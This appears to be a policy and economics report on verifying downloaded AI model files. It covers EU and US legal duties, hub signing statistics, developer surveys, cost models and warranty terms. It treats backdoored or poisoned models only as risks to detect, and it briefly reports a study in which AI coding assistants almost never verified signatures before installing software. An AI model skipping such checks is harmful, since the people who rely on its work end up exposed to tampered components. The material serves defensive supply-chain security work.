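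The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much a firm has added to it, but doesn't reliably indicate how much harm the firm could have done. Someone can plant a backdoor with a tiny fraction of the computing that the threshold requires, or alter the chat template without any.

The threshold also leaves a gap in the documentation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that the upstream firm normally keeps the duties for the model, while the firm that builds on it takes on the duties for the system. (An upstream firm can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding the EU market.) But the upstream firm documents only its own model. If another firm's modification is too small to make that firm a provider, nobody has to update the model's documents to describe the change. An application provider with a high-risk system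 must fill this gap, because it has to document the whole system. For other systems, the gap may remain.

### What application providers owe

The provider of a high-risk system must record the origin of its training data and describe how it used or modified models from other firms. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. This provision addresses the danger of a vendor downloading a tampered model more directly than any other in the Act, and it makes the application provider responsible.

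Article 15 doesn't explicitly require the vendor to verify a downloaded model's signature, though it could be read that way. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail. Firms that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. A vendor therefore can't yet look up whether comparing a hash is enough.

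Nor will an outsider usually check the vendor's answer. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance.

A customer or reseller can also take on all of these duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For example, a bank that bought a general-purpose chatbot and had it rank loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

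The chatbot's original provider would then have to help the bank. A July 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its standard terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This part of Article 25 applies only to firms that supplied a system, and a different paragraph covers firms that supplied only a model.

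### Written agreements, and suppliers nobody has a contract with

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each third party whose systems, models, tools or services it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, added "AI model" to the list, so the requirement now explicitly covers models.

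Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the requirement to make an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The maker of a small, specialised open model therefore needs no agreement with the vendor, while the maker of a large language model does. Oddly, an open-weight provider may be exempt from documenting its model for builders under Article 53, yet have to make an agreement with each one that uses the model in a high-risk system. In practice, a vendor that downloads the model from a hub has a licence but nobody to sign an agreement with.

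Schnurr (2026), an information systems professor, examines these problems in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe. Schnurr points out that a vendor renting a model through a cloud host has a contract with the host but may have none with the model's maker. The maker may not know that anyone is using its model in a high-risk system. If the vendor's AI agent calls outside services as it works, the vendor may not know in advance who its suppliers are.

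Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the vendor. Under the bilateral arrangement, which the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, the vendor would make separate agreements with the host and the maker. Under the sequential arrangement, the maker would inform the host, which would inform the vendor. Schnurr prefers the sequential arrangement because it relies on existing contracts. Its weakness, which he acknowledges, is that Article 25(4) barely covers what firms further upstream owe one another. If the host never obtained the right to pass on the maker's data records, the vendor won't get them.

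His five recommendations are as follows.

- Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4). A supplier could rule out high-risk uses, but the exclusion would not protect one that knew of such a use and accepted it.
- Information should pass along the chain of contracts, and regulators should explain which requests are legitimate. A request would have to relate to a specific legal duty, and a vendor could ask for more about parts that affect the system's risks more.
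- The parties should divide the work by agreement and settle in advance what happens if a supplier fails to deliver. Regulators may need to provide a fallback for serious incidents.
- The way firms share information should depend on how sensitive it is. They could publish general facts, exchange more sensitive ones in confidence, and give the most sensitive to a regulator or trusted third party.
- The AI Office should issue guidance based on real supply chains, stating what information each duty is likely to require.

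The direct-contract rule would make the duty workable by removing it where it is hardest to enforce. In the bank example, neither the maker nor the third party has a contract with the vendor, so neither would owe the vendor anything. The vendor will probably get nothing from them even without the rule, but writing the rule into official guidance would remove its legal argument for asking. The July amendments, which came after Schnurr's paper, did not adopt the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members of the think tank, supported or contributed to the project, though the think tank says the views are the author's own. Microsoft could benefit from a narrower duty because it hosts other firms' models.

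### How far trade secrets limit disclosure

A supplier may refuse to share information because it is a trade secret. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under the paragraphs on original providers and product manufacturers, but it doesn't mention the paragraph on written agreements. Suppliers making those agreements have to rely on recital 88, part of the Act's introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rules.

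Schnurr thinks the recital may cover source code, internal documents and model weights, and adds that suppliers may also regard test results as sensitive. He suggests that the supplier could show details of data sourcing or unfixed vulnerabilities to a regulator instead of the vendor. He accepts that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this, because it requires the supplier to give the information to the vendor. The parties could agree by contract that an auditor will read the supplier's training records and report to the vendor.

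A hash reveals so little that trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold it. Schnurr's lists of what suppliers might share include the model's purpose, known risks, data quality, test results, vulnerabilities and updates, but not hashes or signatures. A vendor that based its agreement on those lists would have to add both.

The Act requires providers and customers to keep a high-risk system's logs only when those logs are under their control. Schnurr notes that a provider that calls a model over a network typically can't see the logs at the model's end. Such a provider might be able to prove what it sent and received, but not which version of the model produced the response.

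### What customers and resellers owe

Article 26 requires a customer to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use, monitor the system, have competent people oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A customer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not require the customer to find out which model the system uses. Under Article 27, a lender that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness must also examine how the system might affect their fundamental rights, and may take into account information from the provider.

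The Act's clearest verification duties fall on importers and distributors. Before an importer sells a high-risk system, it must verify that the provider has assessed the system, prepared the technical documents and added the CE marking, the label that shows compliance with EU product rules. It must not sell the system if it has sufficient reason to think it is falsified. A distributor has fewer documents to check. Both must also make sure that storage and transport don't undermine the system's compliance. That wording suits physical machines better than model files, though it might cover a reseller that let someone alter a model's weights on its server.

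These duties apply to systems, not models, so a hub that hosts only model files appears to have none of them, even though most developers get their models from such hubs.

### The timetable in December 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

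The high-risk duties should also have started in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that made the July amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. (The Parliament's timeline gives an adoption date of 29 May, which the published regulation contradicts.)

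The delay covers Articles 6 to 27, so it also postpones customers' duties and the requirement for written agreements with suppliers. Of the articles in the table above, only 53 and 55 apply today.

A vendor that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same type afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether another round of fine-tuning would.

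In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the lawyer Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time." That is a little harsh on Article 25, which now specifies more of what an original provider must hand over, but the gaps for hubs and small modifications remain.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

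The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, comes closer to requiring application providers to inspect what they download. It sets security requirements for products that contain software. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, expressly including free and open-source ones, so that these don't compromise the product's security. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it. They must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, and protect the product's data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes.

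Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The other duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for credit scoring take effect.

It is unclear how far the due diligence rule applies to a model, because the law defines software as computer code and weights are arguably data. The vendor would be unwise to rely on that argument, since the code that loads the weights clearly counts as software and the product must protect the integrity of its stored data anyway. More importantly, the law covers products but not purely online services. It applies if the bank installs the loan-screening software on its own servers, but probably not if the bank only logs in to a website that the vendor runs.

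Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This spares the vendor a second assessment, but the assessment of general product security then has to cover poisoned models properly, because it may be the only one.

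### Who pays when a bought-in model is defective

Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The main EU law on such compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after that date. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

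If a defect in the tool that drafts doctors' visit notes delays a diagnosis and harms a patient's health, the patient can claim against the vendor that sold the tool. If the defect came from the underlying model, the patient can also claim against the model's maker, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Each company is liable for the full amount, so the vendor can't avoid paying the patient by blaming the model. The two companies can then settle their shares between themselves.

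The vendor may have to bear the whole cost if the model was free. The directive exempts open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity, but it doesn't exempt a firm that builds that software into a commercial product. A university group that gives away a model would probably qualify for the exemption, but a large company that releases one to support its other business might not.

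The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. *Agents IA* contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave such losses with the customer.

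A person wrongly refused a loan therefore can't claim under the directive. She could still sue under discrimination, data protection or general negligence law, but would often have to show what went wrong inside a system she can't examine. The bank can't claim under the directive either, because only individuals can. Its ability to recover its own losses depends mainly on its contract with the vendor, and the vendor's depends on any contracts it has with suppliers.

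The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. By late October, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued that a dangerous product, such as an exploding phone charger, does not count as innovative.

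### The United States

The United States has no federal law that divides these duties among model providers, application providers and customers. Instead, the government has set requirements for the software it buys. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to get software suppliers to state that they followed secure practices. On the standard form, a supplier attested that it kept provenance records for its own code and for third-party components, as far as feasible. OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026. Agencies can still use the form or ask for a bill of materials, but each decides for itself, so a supplier may have to attest to one agency and not to another.

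OMB's rules for buying AI mostly concern documentation and contract terms. Its April 2025 guidance covers terms including who may use the government's data and how an agency can change suppliers. A December 2025 memorandum tells agencies buying large language models to obtain the acceptable use policy and documents such as model cards. Its purpose is to keep political bias out of the models, so a supplier could comply without showing that anyone had checked the weights.

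The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 goes further by directing the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as tampering and poisoned data. It also restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Provenance therefore matters legally, because a contractor can follow that restriction reliably only if it knows which model its products started from.

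Some states regulate developers directly. California has two relevant laws, both in effect since January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data. It also applies to firms that substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning, with no threshold like the EU's one-third. It probably would not cover the bank's vendor, which sells to banks and not to the public. The other law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or theft. Like Article 55 of the EU's Act, it mainly covers the period before release.

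In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. In May 2026 it replaced that law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will still have to give their business customers documentation that describes, among other things, the kinds of data they used for training.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to be able to give applicants it rejects the specific reasons for the rejection, however it made the decision and whoever built the model. The lender therefore needs information from its vendor, but the law doesn't require the vendor to supply it.

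### The loan-screening product under EU law

Suppose the bank is in Frankfurt and the vendor launches the product in early 2028, after the high-risk duties begin. The product is high-risk because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness. This is true even if it only sorts applications for humans to read, because the Act's exclusion for some minor preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people, as this one does.

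As the system's provider, the vendor must document the fine-tuning and the old loan files, guard against a poisoned model, assess its own compliance and have a written agreement with whoever supplied the model. The third party that uploaded the compressed copy is not a new model provider under the Commission's threshold, but it did supply a general-purpose model, so the open-source exemption from written agreements doesn't cover it. If that party is an anonymous account on a hub, the vendor is unlikely to get an agreement. The vendor's safest course is to get the original from a maker or host that will sign one, and then do the compression itself.

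The bank's duties as a deployer include telling applicants that it is using AI. It can rely on its existing compliance with financial governance rules to meet the monitoring duty. If the bank retrains the product on its own loan files in a way the vendor had not planned for, it may become the provider and take over most of the vendor's duties.

If the vendor had launched the product in December 2026 instead, none of these high-risk duties would apply yet. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act would still help the bank. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. When a service supports an important function, these terms include rights of access, inspection and audit. Even a small bank that has to accept most of the vendor's standard terms can cite the act when it asks for someone to compute the hash of the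 model on the vendor's servers.

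## Whether the checks get done, and what would change that

Since few laws yet require anyone to verify a model file, most checks happen only if developers regard them as part of their job.

### Someone else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; final version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviews were about harm from AI in general, not about tampered files. Participants readily accepted that harm was possible, but usually thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

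One engineer built a machine translation demonstration from existing open-source models and software. He did not take full responsibility for the software, because it came from another project. He also did not take responsibility for biased translations, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A participant further upstream compared his work to building pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to produce gun barrels. A technical lead at a virtual reality company, nearer the end of the chain, built his products on the Facebook platform even though he distrusted it.

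If developers think about verification in the same way, the maker of the bank's original model will expect the vendor to check the file, and the vendor will assume the maker or the hub already has. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still cites them to support the point that developers take responsibility only for the parts they control.

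In a later study, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 86 others about how they choose and use other firms' models. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for failures, but only five described looking up information about a model's risks beforehand. One of those five recommended checking a model's loading scripts for malicious code. Half relied on the company that supplied the model or data to have taken precautions. One said of Meta's models that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

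In the survey, 96% of developers rated checking the content of a model's original training data as very or extremely important, but only three interviewees described examining any dataset's content. More than four in five of those surveyed agreed that they lacked staff for this work, and poor documentation was an equally serious complaint. One interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" without defining the term, so his team sometimes had to decide for itself what counted as untrusted. A company that tells its developers to use only "trusted" models will probably have the same problem unless it says what they must check.

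### How often people sign, and how often anyone looks

The best count of signatures on Hugging Face covers 2023 and comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares Hugging Face with three registries of ordinary software, using only packages with at least five versions.

| Registry | What it distributes | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
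|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java software | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Ready-to-run software images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python software | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, uploaders had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to models, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or one for every 6,800 changes. Even the valid signatures gave downloaders little independent assurance, because the site did not publish its uploaders' public keys, and its engineers declined when the researchers asked for them. Downloaders had to trust the site's own label marking a signature as valid.

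These figures predate the OpenSSF signing format and NVIDIA's decision to sign its catalogue, so the share of signed models is probably higher now. They also count signed changes to a repository rather than signatures covering a finished set of model files. Newer counts concern ordinary code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion changes in an archive of public code.

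The differences between registries suggest what makes people sign. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI stopped encouraging them in March 2018, and signing fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began displaying more about where its images came from, and signing rose over the following months. Yet Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signing rates barely changed after SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks, or after the government guidance that followed.

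Requiring signatures doesn't ensure that they're valid. Maven Central requires them, yet more than a quarter of its signatures were invalid. Nearly all the failures involved expired, missing or faulty keys. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its own tool creates them and checks that they work. A model hub that wanted reliable signatures would have to require them and supply a tool that can't produce invalid ones.

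Automatic signing also has a large effect on code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes and found correct signatures on 33% of them. GitHub automatically signs any change that a developer makes through its website. Without those changes and the ones made by bots, the share fell to under 10%. About 87% of the correct signatures therefore came from the website or from bots. Hubs could sign models automatically too, although a hub's signature proves less than the maker's.

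It is harder to find out whether anyone verifies the signatures. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 still called it an open problem to confirm that a downloaded model came unaltered from its claimed author. In the search of Python code described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of provenance checks.

AI coding assistants, which now install much of the software that developers use, seem no more careful. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether assistants would check the evidence that came with research software. They verified something in seven of the 960 trials that included such evidence. They tried to verify an attestation in four of 192 trials, but never tried to verify a signed release in 192 trials. They also made no attempt when the software came with a signature,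 an attestation, a bill of materials and a statement of its official source. Nobody knows whether they would treat a model file differently, but a company that leaves verification to its coding assistant should not assume that it happens. It would be safer to have the installation software refuse anything that fails a check.

### What companies say they do

Companies describe themselves as much more careful. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) draws on a research agency's survey of 1,508 technology staff in eight countries, conducted in January and February. JFrog sells tools that scan and control software and models, so it profits if readers conclude their own controls are inadequate.

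JFrog's summary contrasts the 97% of organisations that claim certified governance of their models with the 53% that run models on their own systems, "pulling from Hugging Face and similar public registries". The detailed results support a milder contrast. Respondents said they mainly obtain models in the following ways.

| Main way of obtaining models | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Commercial service called over a network | 43% |
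| Own trained models, run in-house | 23% |
| Open models from hubs such as Hugging Face, run in-house | 19% |
| Commercial models, run in-house | 11% |
| No AI models | 4% |

The 53% combines all three groups that run models in-house, but only 19% mainly use open models from hubs. JFrog (2026) repeats the larger figure in its press release, saying that 53% "still pull models from public registries". The survey doesn't show that the share is that high, although it could be well above 19%, because the question asked only about the main method and some firms' "own" models probably started as open ones.

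The 97% figure is a smaller error. In the detailed results, 55% of respondents said their organisation used an automated list of approved models and 41% said it kept one by hand, which adds up to 96%. The 97% comes from a different question, about tools that connect models to outside data and services.

The requirements for getting a model onto such a list matter more, but the survey didn't cover whether anyone compares hashes or checks signatures. JFrog itself writes that a list nobody scans for malicious files is "a list of names, not a security control". An approved list could still help if it fixed the exact revision and hash of each model and the company's systems blocked everything else.

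The survey also found that 59% of respondents claimed full visibility of where their production software came from, yet 48% needed a week or more to assemble proof for a compliance audit. JFrog presents this as a contradiction, but the evidence for one is weak because such audits cover many subjects besides provenance. Answers also varied by role, with 64% of top executives saying their company used at least seven programming languages, compared with 35% of staff without management roles. Executives may be similarly optimistic about model checks. All the respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, so the survey does not cover small vendors like the bank's.

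Delays give developers a reason to avoid official checks. Half the respondents said that developers wait a week or longer for approval of a new open-source package, down from 68% a year earlier. If a vendor takes weeks to approve a model, its engineers may already have built a product on an unapproved one.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Verification takes time and money, so economists would ask who can do it at the lowest cost. The least-cost-avoider principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in work on accidents, gives a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Reed and colleagues would take into account a similar idea, "preventive capacity".

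For a model that many people download, the principle seems to favour a single check upstream. Whether it does depends on how many users there are, how well each party can detect a bad file, and how much harm the file could do. The total cost of either arrangement is:

total cost = cost of checking + (chance that the file is bad × share of bad files missed × number of users × harm to each user)

Suppose that one file in 1,000 is bad, a thorough check by the hub costs $5,000, and a check by a user costs $100. These numbers are invented to illustrate when the answer changes.

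| Users | Bad files caught by the hub | Bad files caught by each user | Harm to each user | Total cost if the hub checks | Total cost if every user checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | $50,000 | $15,000 | $110,000 |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | $50,000 | $5,200 | $2,200 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 95% | $50,000 | $15,000 | $102,500 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 95% | $1,000,000 | $205,000 | $150,000 |

If the hub and its users are equally good at detecting problems, the hub should do the check when there are more than 50 users. Better detection by users doesn't change this when the harm is modest, as the third row shows. But once the harm exceeds about $633,000 per user, the users' extra accuracy is worth the cost of a thousand separate checks.

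Users can detect more than a hub can when a problem appears only in their own work. The hub can scan the bank's model for malicious code, but it has no loan applications to use in testing for a backdoor or damage from compression. A user can also detect a change made after the hub's check. Users have no such advantage in a plain signature check, because everyone who compares the same file with the same signature gets the same result.

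The calculation leaves out the warnings users can give each other. If ten of the thousand users each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a bad file, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If that user reports it quickly, the other 990 benefit without checking anything. So a good way to report bad files, and a hub that acts on reports, may be worth more than persuading every user to run a check. This works only if the ten use different methods, because users who all run the same scanner will probably all miss the same file.

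The principle also assigns different parts of the work to different parties. The maker can sign a model more easily than anyone else can establish where it came from. Once the model is signed, the easiest way to verify it may be to build the check into the software that loads models. That software's developers would write the check once, and users would run it without thinking about it. Docker Hub's perfect record suggests that this would work better than asking each user to learn the commands.

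The principle gives responsibility to the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, but that party may have no reason to act. A hub that spends $5,000 to save its users $100,000 is itself $5,000 worse off, so it may not spend the money unless users pay it, a regulator compels it or it expects to lose business otherwise. Someone else may therefore have to provide the money.

### One accountable party or two checks

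CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each activity, to prevent overlaps, but overlapping checks can catch more bad files. If two parties each miss 20% of bad files, and their mistakes are unrelated, then 20% of 20%, or 4%, get past both.

That calculation assumes that neither party becomes less careful because the other is also checking. If each relaxed until it missed 45% of bad files, together they would miss just over 20%, so the two checks would be slightly worse than one careful check and would cost more. If both used the same scanner, they would miss the same 20% of bad files. Two checks also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 3% of good files, the pair will flag almost 6%.

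Shared responsibility can leave nobody to answer for a failure. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that this happens inside organisations when several teams or levels of management share a task. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment across AI supply chains, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Both works are mainly about blame after a failure. They make it plausible that two parties would each check less carefully if both were responsible, but they don't measure how much less, and the case for two checks depends on the size of that effect.

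A sensible compromise is to have two checks and make one party accountable for each. The vendor could be accountable for verifying the signature when it downloads the model, and the bank for running its own test applications before it accepts the product. Neither could then blame the other for a missed check, and the same problem is less likely to get past both checks because their methods differ. This fits CoSAI's rule if the two checks count as separate activities.

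The second check is worth its cost only when the stakes are high enough. In the example with 1,000 users and $1,000,000 of possible harm to each, having both the hub and the users check would cost $115,000 in total, less than if only one of them checked. With $50,000 at stake, the users' checks would cost far more than the harm they prevented.

There also has to be a way to find out whether each party did its check. Ojewale and colleagues point out that in many organisations the evidence of who approved which model version is scattered across software logs, configuration files and email threads. If the vendor's log recorded the result of each signature check and the name of anyone who waived one, the bank could notice the vendor becoming lax about its checks before an incident exposed it.

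### When a rule for one firm makes the product less safe

A firm may also do less because the law requires another firm to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two firms, in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use.

The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise but not lower. Safer products earn more, and the firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Before the developer acts, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

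In the simplest version:

revenue = final safety level

developer's cost = (developer's level)²

specialist's cost = (final level − developer's level)²

In the paper the firms bargain over how to divide the revenue, but the effect is easiest to see if they split it equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the product already reaches. The developer can then add nothing, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs.

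| Regulation | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Safety can fall by more than in this example. With an equal split, a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce final safety by a quarter. A lower minimum would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by carrying on as before.

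A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit and adds only enough safety to keep the specialist in business. Rules for both firms produce the same final safety and leave both better off than with no regulation. The firms need regulation to reach this result because the specialist moves last and would break an informal promise. Once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised.

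Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will reduce safety whenever both firms share the revenue. They also calculated the outcomes of 49,686 games in which firms could invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect.

The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for verification. It assumes that both firms know each other's costs and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. It also treats safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can always make up for what the developer leaves out. That is roughly true of scanning for malicious code, which the specialist can do if the developer doesn't, but not of training records, which the specialist can't reconstruct. Finally, it assumes that revenue rises with safety, but a customer that can't tell whether a model was verified is unlikely to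 pay more for a verified one.

The model has only one developer, so the specialist can't go elsewhere. This matters for the argument that a duty on application providers would improve model providers' records. A rule requiring application providers to use a signed and documented model rewards the model providers that comply, as long as there are several suitable models to choose from. If only one model is suitable, and the rule asks only for checks that the application provider can do alone, the model provider may conclude that it no longer needs to sign or document its model. Lawmakers who want to regulate application providers should therefore either require evidence that only model providers can supply, rather than just a "scan" of the model, or regulate model providers too.

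### What contracts promise

Contracts can also commit each firm to its share of the checking, but many release firms from it instead. The Apache License 2.0, which covers IBM's Granite and many other open models, provides them "as is" and without warranties of any kind. A vendor that downloads a model under those terms has no promise from the maker that the files are intact or that the model card is accurate.

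The same licence does help a little with provenance. Anyone who passes on modified files must add prominent notices saying they changed them. A third party that compresses a Granite model therefore has to mark the altered files, but it doesn't have to explain what it did or supply a hash. The licence also lets people who redistribute the work charge for a warranty, provided they give it on their own responsibility, so a catalogue operator could sell a warranty on a free model whose maker offers none.

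Cloud contracts usually promise that a service will be available for a certain share of the time, and give the customer credits if it isn't. A host could keep that promise while running a more compressed model than the one it advertises. Hubs promise even less. Under Hugging Face's reported cap on liability, someone who downloaded a model for free could expect little or no compensation.

Such limits weaken a vendor's incentive to check. Suppose a bad model would cost the bank $1,000,000, one model in 1,000 is bad, and a $100 check would catch 80% of the bad ones. If the vendor had to pay for the whole loss, the check would save it an average of $800. If the contract capped its liability at an annual fee of $20,000, the check would save it an average of only $16, less than the check costs. The bank would bear the rest of the loss, but it may not have the files needed to run the check itself.

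One developer in the study by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues described putting disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. But disclaimers don't remove every incentive to check. The company whose name is on a product may lose customers over a fault that began elsewhere, and the virtual reality lead whom Widder and Nafus interviewed worried about flaws in the code because "it looks bad on us". However, reputation is an incentive only when customers learn what went wrong.

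A useful warranty would promise only what the party giving it can check. The bank's vendor could warrant that the model on its servers has a stated hash, that it came from a named revision of a named original, and that the vendor will give notice before changing it. If any of this proved false, the vendor would refund the fee and pay for the bank to repeat its tests. An honest vendor that verifies its files takes little risk by agreeing. It can't honestly warrant that the model has no backdoor, because no known test can rule one out. The bank could still make the vendor bear some of that risk, but it should expect to pay more.

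As with audit rights, a large bank can insist on such a warranty more easily than a small one. If a bank demands the warranty and the vendor's host offers none, the vendor has to carry the risk itself, buy insurance or run the model on its own machines. Small banks could strengthen their position by agreeing on a standard clause and refusing to buy without it, since a vendor can turn away one credit union more easily than several hundred.
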